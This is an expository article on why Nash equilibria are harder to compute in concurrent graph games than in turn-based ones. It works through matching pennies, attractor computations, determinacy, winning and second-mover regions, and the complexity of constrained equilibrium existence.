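# Why Nash equilibria are harder to compute in graph games with simultaneous moves than in turn-based ones

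## Graph games, turns, simultaneous moves and equilibria

In a graph game, players move one token through a finite set of states, usually forever. Computer scientists use graph games to reason about programs, controllers and network devices that keep reacting to one another. Each state stands for a situation the whole system can be in, and the token marks the current one. The sequence of states the token visits is called the play, and each player wants the play to have some property, such as passing through a particular state. The players may take turns or all choose at the same moment. This difference matters even in a game where each player makes only one decision.

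The token starts on a state called *start*, and two players each pick 0 or 1. The token moves to a state called *same* if the picks agree and to one called *different* if they differ, then stays there forever. Player 1 wins if the token reaches *same*, and player 2 wins if it reaches *different*.

Suppose first that the players take turns. Player 1 picks a number, then player 2 sees it, picks the other number and wins. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only their own plan. In this game, one equilibrium is for player 1 to pick 0 and player 2 to pick the opposite of whatever player 1 picked.

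If the players pick at the same moment, there are four combinations to check. When both pick 0, the token goes to *same*, and player 2 would have won by picking 1. When player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks 1, player 1 loses and would have won by picking 1. In the other two combinations, the loser could also have won by switching. This game, known as matching pennies, therefore has no equilibrium unless the players may randomize. If each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, each wins half the time and neither can improve on that alone. In larger graph games where players may randomize, no algorithm can tell in general whether an equilibrium exists. So anyone who must find an equilibrium in a graph game, or show that there is none, needs to know whether the players move in turns or simultaneously before choosing a method.

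### States, actions and transition tables

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, define a concurrent game by its parts. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of players and a finite set of actions. For every state and every player there is a list, never empty, of the actions open to that player there. And every state has a transition table, which gives the next state for each combination of actions, one action per player. When the token arrives at a state, the players choose simultaneously, the table fixes the next state, and the same thing happens again there, without end. In the simultaneous version of the small game, the table at *start* looks like this:

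| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 picks 0 | *same* | *different* |
| Player 1 picks 1 | *different* | *same* |

A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which, at every state, at most one player has more than one action available. In the turn-based version of the small game, player 2 has a single action, *wait*, at *start*, so the table there has one column. Player 1's 0 leads to a new state *picked 0*, and 1 leads to a new state *picked 1*. At both new states player 1 can only wait, so the table has one row. From *picked 0*, player 2's 0 leads to *same* and 1 leads to *different*; from *picked 1*, 0 leads to *different* and 1 leads to *same*. Since turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games, any algorithm for concurrent games also works on them, so allowing simultaneous moves can't make a problem easier.

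The tables can be very large because each needs one entry per combination of actions. A state where two players have two actions each needs 4 entries, one with ten such players needs 1,024, and one with twenty needs more than a million. When an algorithm is described as fast "in the size of the game", that size includes these tables. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the growth depends only on the players who have a real choice. If no state has more than *c* such players, and no player has more than *k* actions, a table has at most *k* to the power *c* entries. In a turn-based game, *c* is 1, and the table has one entry for each action available to the player who chooses. A more compact encoding can shorten some tables but not all of them, because there are more possible tables than short descriptions.

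A play is an infinite sequence of states, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, explains why infinite plays are useful even for modelling machines that will eventually break. His example is a hydroelectric dam that must meet every request for power. There is no sensible upper bound on the number of requests, so it is simpler not to set one. Games that end also fit the model, because their final states lead back to themselves, as *same* and *different* do.

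A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action after every history. A pure strategy never randomises, a randomised one may give a probability for each available action, and a stationary one depends only on the current state. Stationary strategies are easy to store but sometimes too weak. Suppose one player alone decides at a state *hub* whether the token goes to *x* or *y*, and it returns to *hub* from either. To visit both *x* and *y* again and again, the player has to alternate, which a pure stationary strategy cannot do because it always picks the same action at *hub*. Henzinger and Thejaswini object that a stationary strategy makes a robot repeat itself every time it returns to a place. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. If the tables involve no chance, a starting state and a profile of pure strategies determine exactly one play. Some authors let a table give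 probabilities for the next state, and such games are called stochastic.

### Objectives

A player's objective is the set of plays that the player wins. The player's payoff is 1 for a play in this set and 0 for any other. Six types of objective cover most of the literature on pure equilibria.

| Objective | A play wins if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability | it visits a target state at least once | a message arrives |
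| Safety | it never visits a forbidden state | the reservoir never floods |
| Büchi | it visits a target state infinitely often | a device gets through again and again, forever |
| Co-Büchi | it visits the forbidden states only finitely often | collisions on a network eventually stop for good |
| Parity | every state carries a number, and the smallest number that recurs forever is even | with repair = 0, fault = 1 and normal running = 2, either faults stop for good or repairs never cease |
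| Muller | every state has a colour, and the set of colours that recur forever is on a given list | two antennas either both keep sending or both fall silent |

Reachability and safety objectives depend on which states the play visits at all, while the other four depend only on which states it visits infinitely often, so the start of the play does not affect whether they are met. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are special cases of parity objectives. For Büchi, number the target states 0 and the rest 1. For co-Büchi, number the forbidden states 1 and the rest 2. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) defines parity objectives by the largest number that occurs infinitely often, whereas Bouyer and colleagues use the smallest, but this changes only the numbering.

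### Nash equilibrium, and four different tasks

Write σ for a strategy profile, σᵢ for player *i*'s part of it, and (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) for the profile in which player *i* switches to σ′ᵢ while everyone else stays put. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium from a state *s* if, for every player *i* and every strategy σ′ᵢ of that player,

payoffᵢ(*s*, σ) ≥ payoffᵢ(*s*, (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ)).

When payoffs are only 0 and 1, a winner has nothing to gain, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no loser could have won by changing their own strategy alone.

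A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Brice gives the example of Adélaïde and Barthélémy, who take turns deciding whether to sign a document. Both earn money if both sign, and neither earns anything otherwise. Signing is an equilibrium, but refusing whatever happens is also one, because neither player gains by signing alone. The second equilibrium is strange, since Barthélémy would hurt himself by refusing if Adélaïde did sign. A stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such threats by requiring an equilibrium after every possible history. Nash equilibrium allows them, and methods for finding Nash equilibria rely heavily on this. They look for a play to agree on and a punishment, which is how the other players respond to a deviation so that the deviator does not gain. The punishers may ruin their own chances in the process.

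"Solving" a graph game can mean any of four things. The first is finding out who has a winning strategy, which is one that wins whatever the other players do. In Brice's dam game, the weather is an opponent, and the dam wins by releasing water whenever the level might become high, because one spell of rain at a high level can cause a flood that no later decision prevents. A player's winning region is the set of states from which that player has a pure winning strategy against all the others together.

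The existence problem is to decide whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium from a given starting state. Turn-based games with the objectives in the table always have one, so the problem is interesting only when players move simultaneously.

The constrained existence problem is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie between given bounds. We can check whether player 1 can win in equilibrium by setting both of player 1's bounds to 1 and letting every other player's payoff range from 0 to 1. If every player's payoff may range from 0 to 1, the bounds exclude nothing and the problem becomes the existence problem, so the constrained problem is at least as hard. It also usually matters more in practice, because a game may have equilibria like the one in which nobody signs. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, studies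 the related problems of whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners and whether some equilibrium has a set of winners that no play of the game could enlarge.

Finally, one may want the equilibrium itself, but an algorithm can report that one exists without producing it. A pure strategy has to cover infinitely many histories, so it is not obvious that it can be written down. Bouyer and colleagues prove that if a pure equilibrium exists for objectives like those above, then there is one with the same payoffs whose play consists of a finite stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever, with neither part longer than the square of the number of states. This result describes only the play, and the strategies must also specify how to punish each possible deviation.

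### Words for how hard a problem is

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. No such algorithm is known. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The hardest of these, the PSPACE-complete problems, are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

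These classes describe the worst case, and Brice warns against reading too much into them because people use exponential-time algorithms every day, sometimes choosing them over polynomial ones that are awkward to program or slow on small inputs. Undecidability is different, because no general algorithm exists for an undecidable problem.

### Why let players move at once?

Turn-based games are much better behaved, but many systems have no turns. Bouyer and colleagues describe two users who share a wireless channel. In each time slot, a user either transmits or waits, and if both transmit, both transmissions fail. Every attempt uses energy, and in the smallest version each user has energy for only one, so a collision leaves both with no energy and no success. In every equilibrium, the two transmit in different slots and each succeeds once. A turn-based model would remove the users' problem,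 because one of them would see the other's decision for the current slot before choosing.

The same paper also models devices that choose their transmission power. A device that raises its power gets more bandwidth but uses more energy and interferes with its neighbour. When two devices can each raise their power or leave it unchanged at every step, there are two families of pure equilibria, one in which both settle permanently at the first power level and one in which both settle permanently at the second.

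Timed systems are an even clearer example. In a timed game, every player chooses an action and a delay, and the player with the shortest delay decides the next move. A turn-based game, which assigns each state to the player who moves there, cannot model this, because who moves depends on the delays the players choose in that state. Bhaduri also gives the example of robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, which act at the same time and have their own objectives that need not conflict.

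### What players see, and whether they may toss coins

Two papers can both study "Nash equilibria in concurrent games" and still reach different answers, because the phrase leaves two choices open.

Models of games with simultaneous moves differ in what a strategy may depend on. Bouyer and colleagues let players see only the sequence of states, because participants in a distributed system often notice only the effect of an action. Henzinger and Thejaswini include every player's action in the history. For example, three devices might agree to transmit one after another, and a slot might fail because two of them transmitted. If actions are visible, everyone knows which device broke the agreement, and the others can punish it. If the state records only "collision", the device whose turn it was cannot tell which of the other two to blame. Both are suspects, so a punishment has to work against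 either. In a turn-based game the difference disappears, since only the player who chooses at a state can have deviated there. The states-only model is also more general, because one can make actions visible in it by replacing each state with several copies, one for each combination of actions that could have led there.

The other choice is whether players may randomise. "Strategy" without an adjective means a pure strategy here. If players randomise, a strategy profile determines a probability distribution over plays instead of a single play, and a player's payoff becomes the probability of winning or, more generally, the expected payoff. A pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players may randomise. Against opponents who use pure strategies, a randomised deviation can only produce plays that some pure deviation could also produce, so if no pure deviation wins, the randomised one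 wins with probability zero.

Finding randomised equilibria is much harder than checking that pure equilibria still hold when randomisation is allowed. If a device's strategy is to transmit with probability one half and it transmits five times in a row, it may have deviated or the run may be due to chance. The history alone can't show which, so it is no longer clear who counts as a suspect. Ummels and Wojtczak showed in 2011 that the existence of a randomised equilibrium is undecidable even when transitions are deterministic, and Bouyer and colleagues cite that result as their reason for considering only pure strategies.

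## Find out which player can force a win

Players can punish someone who breaks an agreement only if, acting together, they can stop that person from winning. To find equilibria, we therefore need to analyze a game between two sides, A and B, in which B wins exactly the plays that A loses. Both sides use pure strategies. The task is to find the states from which A has a winning strategy and those from which B has one. A and B can't both have a winning strategy from the same state, because if each followed theirs, both would win the same play.

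### Working backwards from the target

Suppose the players take turns, A wants the token to reach a target state *t*, and B wants to keep it away from *t* forever. Here is a game with six states.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Joins A's set in round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *t* | nobody | *t* | 0 |
| *p* | A | *t*, *u* | 1 |
| *q* | B | *t*, *p* | 2 |
| *r* | A | *q*, *u* | 3 |
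| *u* | A | *u*, *w* | never |
| *w* | B | *r*, *u* | never |

The method starts with a set that contains only *t* and adds states in rounds. In round 1, *p* joins because A can move from there to *t*. The state *q* does not join yet, because B could move from there to *p*, which was not in the set when the round began. In round 2, *q* joins because both of B's moves from it lead into the set. In round 3, *r* joins because A can move from there to *q*. Round 4 adds nothing, because B can move from *w* to *u*, where A can only stay or go back to *w*.

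Written as a formula, the rule is

W₀ = {*t*},
Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {A's states with some next state in Wₖ} ∪ {B's states with every next state in Wₖ}.

Once the set stops growing, computer scientists call it the attractor of *t*, and *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) defines it by the same recursion. It is A's winning region. At a state that joined in round *k*, either it is A's turn and A can move to a state that joined earlier, or it is B's turn and all of B's moves lead to such states. The token therefore reaches *t* within *k* moves. A's strategy is stationary and moves from *p* to *t* and from *r* to *q*.

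From any state outside the attractor, B can keep the token outside forever, and so away from *t*. Each of B's states there has at least one move that stays outside, and every move from A's states there stays outside, since otherwise the state would have joined the attractor. In the example, B does this by always moving from *w* to *u*. *A Time-Efficient Algorithm for Solving Finite Reachability and Safety Games* (2024) states as a theorem that the attractor is one player's winning region and all the remaining states form the other's.

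To compute the attractor, the algorithm gives each of B's states a counter that starts at its number of outgoing moves. When a state joins the attractor, the algorithm goes through the moves that lead into it and subtracts one from the counter of each B state they come from. A state of B joins when its counter reaches zero, and a state of A joins as soon as the algorithm finds one move from it into the attractor. In the example, the counter at *q* goes from 2 to 1 when *t* joins and to 0 when *p* joins, while the counter at *w* stops at 1. The algorithm looks at each move at most once, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of moves. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) shows that only the moves leading into the attractor add to the running time.

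### When every state belongs to somebody

A two-player win/lose game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. The argument above shows that a turn-based reachability game is determined from every state. If A has no winning strategy in a win/lose game, then each strategy of A loses to some strategy of B, but B might need a different one each time. If the game is also determined, B has a single strategy that beats them all.

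David Gale and F. M. Stewart began the study of determinacy for infinite games in 1953. In their games, two players take turns moving forever, each sees all earlier moves, and the starting player wins if the resulting sequence of moves belongs to a fixed set. A turn-based graph game fits this format once we add forced moves so that the turns strictly alternate. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) gives the short proof for the simplest objectives, where one player wins only by reaching some goal after finitely many moves. Suppose that player has no winning strategy. Then the opponent can always move so that the player still has none, because if every available move led to a position the player could win from, the player would already have had a winning strategy before that move. The opponent keeps moving this way, so the player never reaches the goal and the opponent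 wins. This covers both reachability and safety objectives, because when one player tries to reach a set of positions, the other tries to avoid it.

A Büchi objective is harder, because no finite part of a play settles whether the token will visit the target infinitely often. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that determinacy holds for all Borel objectives, meaning those we can build from reachability-like conditions by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. "The token visits the target at least *n* times" is a reachability-like condition for each *n*, and a Büchi objective requires it for every *n*, so it is Borel. The other objectives in the report's list, up to and including Muller objectives, are also Borel. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) uses the fact that every objective a finite automaton can recognise is Borel.

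Martin's proof is much more demanding than the one for reachability. Manthe notes that it needs far more of set theory than most theorems do, and wrote it out in about 5,000 lines of the proof-checking language Lean. Undetermined turn-based games do exist, even when each player has only two possible moves, but the usual way to get one is to use the axiom of choice to produce a winning set that nobody could write down. In practice, people who work with turn-based graph games can therefore assume determinacy, whereas with simultaneous moves it can fail even in a game given by a table with two rows and two columns.

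### One action against every reply

In a concurrent game, A has to choose without knowing what B is choosing. The backward computation therefore needs a stricter test. A state joins A's region only if A has one action that leads into the region whatever B does:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {states where some action of A leads into Wₖ against every action of B}.

If A picks the row of the transition table and B picks the column, the test is whether some row lies entirely in Wₖ. In a turn-based game, this reduces to the earlier rule. Where only A has a choice, each row has one entry, so it is enough for one entry to be in Wₖ. Where only B has a choice, the table has a single row, so all its entries must be in Wₖ.

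de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, prove that this computation finds exactly the states from which A can be sure of reaching the target. It runs in time linear in the number of table entries. A again has a stationary pure strategy, and the token arrives after at most as many rounds as the game has states. So A's region has lost none of its good properties.

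B wants to avoid *t* forever, so it is easier to find B's winning region by starting with a large set and shrinking it. The computation starts with all states except *t* and repeatedly deletes every state where B has no single action that keeps the token in the set whatever A does, until there are no more states to delete. In the table, a state survives if some column lies entirely inside the current set. The remaining states are B's winning region, because from there B can play such a column in every round. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) bounds the number of deletion passes by the number of states.

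The next example is a game with four states. State *t* is A's target, state *z* is losing for A, and the token never leaves either one. At *s1* and *s2*, A chooses *a0* or *a1* and B chooses *b0* or *b1*.

| At *s1* | *b0* | *b1* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a0* | *t* | *s2* |
| *a1* | *s2* | *s2* |

| At *s2* | *b0* | *b1* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a0* | *t* | *z* |
| *a1* | *z* | *t* |

At *s2*, the players play matching pennies, and A wins if the two numbers are equal. At *s1*, A wins immediately if both play 0, and otherwise the token moves to *s2*.

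A's region starts as {*t*}. Every row at *s2* contains a *z*, so *s2* does not join the region. At *s1*, row *a0* contains *t* and *s2*, and row *a1* contains only *s2*. Neither row lies inside {*t*}, so *s1* does not join either. The computation stops in its first round, and A can force a win only from *t*.

The computation of B's region starts with {*s1*, *s2*, *z*}. The first round removes *s2* because every column there contains a *t*. It keeps *s1* because column *b1* leads to *s2* in both rows, and *s2* was still in the set when the round began. The second round starts with {*s1*, *z*} and removes *s1*, because *b1* now leads out of the set and so does *b0*, which leads to *t* or *s2*. B can therefore force a win only from *z*.

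That leaves *s1* and *s2*, where neither player can force a win. At *s2*, any action that either player fixes in advance loses to one of the opponent's actions. At *s1*, B can avoid an immediate loss by playing *b1*, but this only moves the token to *s2*, where B cannot guarantee a win.

The Gale–Stewart argument fails at exactly one step. From a state outside A's region, B still has an answer to each of A's actions that keeps the token outside. At *s2*, B answers *a0* with *b1* and *a1* with *b0*. In a turn-based game, B sees A's action before answering. Here B has to choose a column without seeing A's row, and neither column works against both rows.

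Repeating the choice doesn't let either player force a win, at least as long as the thrower may not choose throws at random. De Alfaro and colleagues describe a game in which one player throws a snowball at the left or the right window while the other stands behind one of them. They repeat this until a throw hits. A pure strategy fixes each throw from the history, so for every pure strategy of the thrower, the other player has a strategy that dodges every throw. The dodger can't guarantee safety either, because any fixed rule for where to stand loses to some first throw.

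Splitting each simultaneous choice into two successive ones, with a state in between, does not guarantee determinacy. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015) shows that this translation works only if the players cannot distinguish the states in between, so that nobody learns anything from moving later. The theorems of Gale, Stewart and Martin don't cover games with hidden moves, because they require each player to see all earlier moves. Some tables preserve determinacy even though both players have a real choice, but the one at *s2* does not.

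### What it is worth to move second

Suppose B now moves first at *s1* and *s2*, and A sees B's move before choosing. From *s2*, A copies B's number and the token goes to *t*. From *s1*, if B plays *b0*, A plays *a0* and wins at once. If B plays *b1*, the token goes to *s2* whatever A does, and A wins there by copying B's number. So A wins from both states.

If A moves first instead, B wins from both *s1* and *s2*. At *s2*, B picks the number A did not pick, and the token goes to *z*. At *s1*, B plays *b1*, which leads to *s2* whichever action A chose, and then B wins from *s2* in the same way.

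| State | Both at once | B moves first | A moves first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *t* | A | A | A |
| *s1* | nobody | A | B |
| *s2* | nobody | A | B |
| *z* | B | B | B |

A player's second-mover region is the set of states from which they could force a win if they saw the others' actions each round before choosing their own. In the example, A's second-mover region is {*t*, *s1*, *s2*} and B's is {*z*, *s1*, *s2*}. A player who can win without this information can also win with it, so each player's winning region lies inside their second-mover region. The second-mover region can be much larger, as it is here.

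The backward computation finds second-mover regions with one change to its test. A state joins A's second-mover region if, for every action of B, A has some action that leads into the region. This means every column must contain a good entry, but the entries can be in different rows. The region starts as {*t*}. State *s2* joins in round 1 because column *b0* has *t* in its top row and column *b1* has *t* in its bottom row. State *s1* joins in round 2 because *s2* is now a good entry in column *b1*.

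In *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) study the "sequential version" of a concurrent game, a turn-based game in which player A always acts first. In one of their examples, B can keep A from the target forever when moving second, but has no such guarantee when both players move simultaneously. Replacing a concurrent game with a turn-based version can therefore change which player can force a win.

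### No winning strategy, no pure equilibrium

When two players have opposite objectives, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium from a state *s* exactly when A or B has a winning strategy from *s*, so the winning regions also show where pure equilibria exist.

Suppose A has a winning strategy from *s* and uses it, while B uses any strategy. A wins, so A has nothing to gain by changing. B can't gain by changing either, because A's strategy beats every strategy B could use. So this pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The same reasoning works if B has the winning strategy.

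Conversely, suppose a pair of strategies (σ_A, σ_B) is an equilibrium from *s*. Exactly one player wins the resulting play. If A wins, B could not have won by switching to another strategy while A kept σ_A. So σ_A beats every strategy of B, which makes it a winning strategy. If B wins, σ_B is a winning strategy for the same reason.

So a turn-based game with opposite Borel objectives has a pure equilibrium from every state, but the example has one only from *t* and *z*. If the game starts at *s1* and both players plan to play 0 everywhere, the token goes straight to *t*. B would do better to play *b1* at both *s1* and *s2*, which takes the token through *s2* to *z*. A would then switch to *a1* at *s2* and win. B would respond by switching to *b0* at *s2*, A would switch back to *a0*, and so on without end.

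The proof uses the fact that one player's loss is the other's win. When objectives overlap, an equilibrium can exist even if no player can force a win. For example, neither user of the wireless channel can force a success, but in some equilibria both succeed.

### A turn-based game for each player

We can get each player's winning region from a turn-based game, so simultaneous moves don't make these regions hard to compute.

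*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) describes the construction. To find A's winning region, it lets A move first. It keeps all the original states and gives them to A. For each state *s* and each action *a* available to A there, it adds a state (*s*, *a*) that belongs to B. From *s*, A moves to one of the states (*s*, *a*). From (*s*, *a*), B picks an action *b*, and the token moves to the state that the table at *s* gives for *a* and *b*. The objective ignores the added states. In the four-state example, this adds six states, and the new game has sixteen moves, six for A and ten for B (one for each table entry).

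A has a winning strategy in this turn-based game exactly when A has one in the concurrent game. B now sees A's action before replying, but this doesn't help against a winning pure strategy, which already has to beat every strategy of B, including those that happen to contain the best reply in every round. Conversely, a strategy that wins the turn-based game also gives A a win in the concurrent game, because the only extra states in the history record A's own actions, which A already knows. The proof puts no restriction on the objective, so the construction works for any set of winning plays.

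To find B's winning region, we need the other game, in which B moves first, because each game is reliable only for the player who moves first. The game where A moves first correctly shows that A wins from *t* alone, but it also shows B winning from *s1*, *s2* and *z*, which are the states from which B wins when moving second.

This is true in general. When one player moves first, the game is determined for Borel objectives, so the second mover wins from every state where the first mover does not. Each player's second-mover region therefore consists of all the states outside the other player's winning region. The two winning regions determine all four regions, and the states in neither winning region are those in both second-mover regions.

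It also explains why the direct computation on the tables was just as fast as the turn-based one. The state (*s*, *a*) stands for row *a* of the table at *s*. Its counter tracks how many entries in the row don't yet lead into A's region, and *s* joins the region when the counter of one of its rows reaches zero.

For a Büchi objective, we can run the backward computation repeatedly on the converted game:

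1. Find the states from which A can force at least one visit to a target. B wins from all the others.
2. Find the states from which B can force the token into one of those others. B wins from these too, since the start of a play doesn't matter.
3. Delete everything from which B wins and begin again with what is left. Stop when there is nothing to delete.

From any surviving state, A can force the token to visit a target without leaving the surviving set, and can repeat this forever. Every pass except the last deletes at least one state, so there is at most one more pass than there are states, and each pass takes linear time. The same method works for co-Büchi objectives with the players exchanged.

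Murano and colleagues therefore place reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives in P for concurrent games. Reachability is already among the hardest problems in P in turn-based games, so simultaneous moves do not raise the complexity class. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tables. With more than two players, we can merge a player's opponents into a single opponent B, whose actions are the combinations of theirs. The tables already have an entry for each combination, so merging does not enlarge them.

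It also does not matter here whether players see each other's actions or only the states, although this does affect who counts as a suspect. Suppose A has a winning strategy that uses B's past actions. If A can see only the states, A can pick a sequence of actions by B that would have produced those states and respond as if B had played it. The resulting play could have occurred under the original strategy, so A wins it.

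When players move simultaneously, the two winning regions are no longer guaranteed to cover all the states. *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2000) lists this guarantee, called determinacy, as one of two fundamental properties of turn-based games that concurrent games violate. In a turn-based game, computing A's region is enough, because B wins from everywhere else. In a concurrent game, if A cannot force a win from a state, we know only that B could win from there if B saw A's actions before choosing its own, which B usually doesn't.

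## Find an equilibrium when players take turns

When players take turns, we can build an equilibrium out of winning regions. The method has four steps.

1. For each player, compute the winning region against all the others together.
2. Choose who is to lose.
3. Find a play from the starting state on which exactly the chosen players lose and no loser ever enters their own winning region.
4. Tell every player to follow this play, and to join in a punishment if somebody leaves it.

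If step 3 finds nothing, no pure equilibrium has exactly those losers, and we return to step 2 to choose a different set. Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, proves that this method works for Borel objectives that don't depend on any finite initial part of the play, such as Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives. It also works for reachability. Safety needs a small change. A player whose forbidden state has been visited has lost for good, so only the play up to that visit has to stay out of that player's winning region.

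### A game with three possible plays

The token starts at *v0*. It never leaves *a*, *b* or *c*.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Who wins if the token ends here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v0* | A | *a*, *v1* | |
| *v1* | B | *b*, *c* | |
| *a* | nobody | *a* | A |
| *b* | nobody | *b* | B |
| *c* | nobody | *c* | A and B |

A's winning region is {*v0*, *a*, *c*}. A can guarantee a win from *v0* by moving to *a*, but not from *v1*, where B may choose *b*. B's winning region is {*v1*, *b*, *c*}, which excludes *v0* because A can move to *a* from there.

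Only B loses in the play that ends in *a*. That play passes through *v0* and *a*, which both lie outside B's region, so it is an equilibrium outcome. The play that ends in *c* has no losers, so it is also an equilibrium outcome. In the play that ends in *b*, A loses even though the play starts at *v0*, inside A's region. A could have won by moving to *a* instead, so this play is not an equilibrium outcome.

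Step 4 is not needed in this game, because no loser ever gets to move. Suppose instead that A wins only at *c*, and B wins at *a* and *c*. A's region shrinks to {*c*}. A now loses the play that ends in *a*, which is still an equilibrium outcome only if B plans to move from *v1* to *b*. If B planned to move to *c*, A would go to *v1* and win. B would also lose at *b*, so B's plan is a self-harming threat, which Nash equilibrium allows.

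### Why the method works

All players follow a play that passes the test in step 3. If player *i* makes a different move at a state *s*, the others switch to a joint strategy against *i*. They know whom to punish because only the player who moves at *s* could have left the play there.

A winner has no reason to deviate. If *i* is a loser, *s* lies outside *i*'s winning region, so *i* has no winning strategy from *s*. By determinacy, the other players together then have a winning strategy from *s*, which makes *i* lose whatever *i* does at *s*, including the move *i* has just made. Without determinacy, the others might have no single strategy that works against everything *i* could do.

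The test also never rejects an equilibrium. If the play entered a losing player's winning region, that player could follow the same play up to that point and then switch to a winning strategy, so the profile would not be an equilibrium. This half of the proof does not use determinacy.

Ummels extends the argument to randomised strategies. If a player switches to a winning strategy on first entering their winning region, their probability of winning rises by the probability that they would have entered the region and still lost. In an equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so that probability must be zero. Therefore, if a randomised equilibrium makes some players win with probability 1 and others lose with probability 1, at least one of its plays passes the test, and a pure equilibrium gives those players the same results.

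Equilibria that use probabilities between 0 and 1 can give a player a chance of winning that no pure equilibrium gives. In the original game, suppose B plans to move to *c*, and A moves to *v1* with probability 1/3 and to *a* otherwise. Then A always wins and B wins with probability 1/3. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. In every pure equilibrium, B wins either always or never.

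### Why an equilibrium always exists

Step 3 succeeds for at least one choice of losers. Suppose each player follows any pure strategy until the token first enters their winning region, then switches to a winning strategy. Every player whose region the token enters wins the resulting play, so the token never enters a loser's region and the play passes the test.

For parity objectives this gives a simple procedure, because winning strategies can be stationary. The procedure fixes one move at every state, choosing the owner's winning move if the state lies in the owner's winning region and any move otherwise. It then follows these moves from the start until a state repeats, after which the play loops.

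In the original game, the procedure sends the token from *v0* to *a*, so B loses, although both players win in another equilibrium. Ummels makes the same complaint about an earlier algorithm by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues, which can return an equilibrium where everyone loses even if everyone wins in another.

Chatterjee and colleagues had proved that equilibria exist for all ω-regular objectives, those a finite automaton can recognise, which include all six types in the report's list. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, credit Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman with the older idea of using Martin's determinacy theorem to show that turn-based games with Borel payoffs always have an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If only finitely many payoffs are possible, as with winning and losing, an exact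 equilibrium exists. With infinitely many, an exact equilibrium may not exist. For example, a lone player who earns 1 − 1/*n* for stopping after *n* rounds, and nothing for never stopping, has no best strategy.

*Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) extends these results to countably many players. This is useful for open systems, where new participants may keep joining with no known limit on their number.

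### From winning strategies to equilibria in general

Players often care about more than winning and losing. A two-player game with several outcomes can still be turned into a win/lose game by labelling each outcome as a win for player 1 or for player 2. *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2018) shows that if every such labelling gives a determined game, then the original game has a pure equilibrium, under mild conditions on the players' preferences.

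The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes and the players rank them in opposite orders. Let *m* be the best outcome for which player 1 can force a result at least as good. Player 1 can't force a result better than *m*, so by determinacy player 2 can force a result that is *m* or worse for player 1. If both use these strategies, the result is *m*. Player 1 can't get anything better by deviating. If player 2 deviates, the result is still at least as good as *m* for player 1, so it is no better than *m* for player 2.

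This theorem requires only a set of strategies for each player and an outcome for each pair of strategies, not a graph or a tree. Le Roux gives counterexamples to simple versions of it with three players. Turn-based graph games have more structure, because players can see a deviation and react to it. Le Roux and Pauly use this in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) to show that, under some general conditions, if the two-player win/lose versions of a game have finite-memory winning strategies, then the full game, with many players and outcomes, has a finite-memory equilibrium. Each player may have a different type of objective.

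Their construction starts from what each player can guarantee alone and then adds punishments. In one of their examples, player 1 moves a token either to an end state *x* or to player 2, who moves it either to an end state *y* or back to player 1. Both would most like to pass the token back and forth forever. Of the two end states, player 1 prefers *x* and player 2 prefers *y*. The construction has player 1 go to *x* at once, the best player 1 can guarantee, and has player 2 plan to go to *y* if given the token. This is an equilibrium, but so is passing the token forever, which both players prefer.

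### What it costs to ask for particular winners

Ummels proves that the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for co-Büchi and parity objectives but solvable in polynomial time for Büchi objectives. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, list it as NP-complete for reachability and safety objectives as well.

For co-Büchi objectives, we can compute the winning regions in polynomial time. Choosing the losers is harder, because *k* players whose results we leave open can split into winners and losers in 2 to the power *k* ways. Ummels shows that this choice can encode the NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can set variables to true or false so that every clause in a given list, such as "*x* or not *y*", holds.

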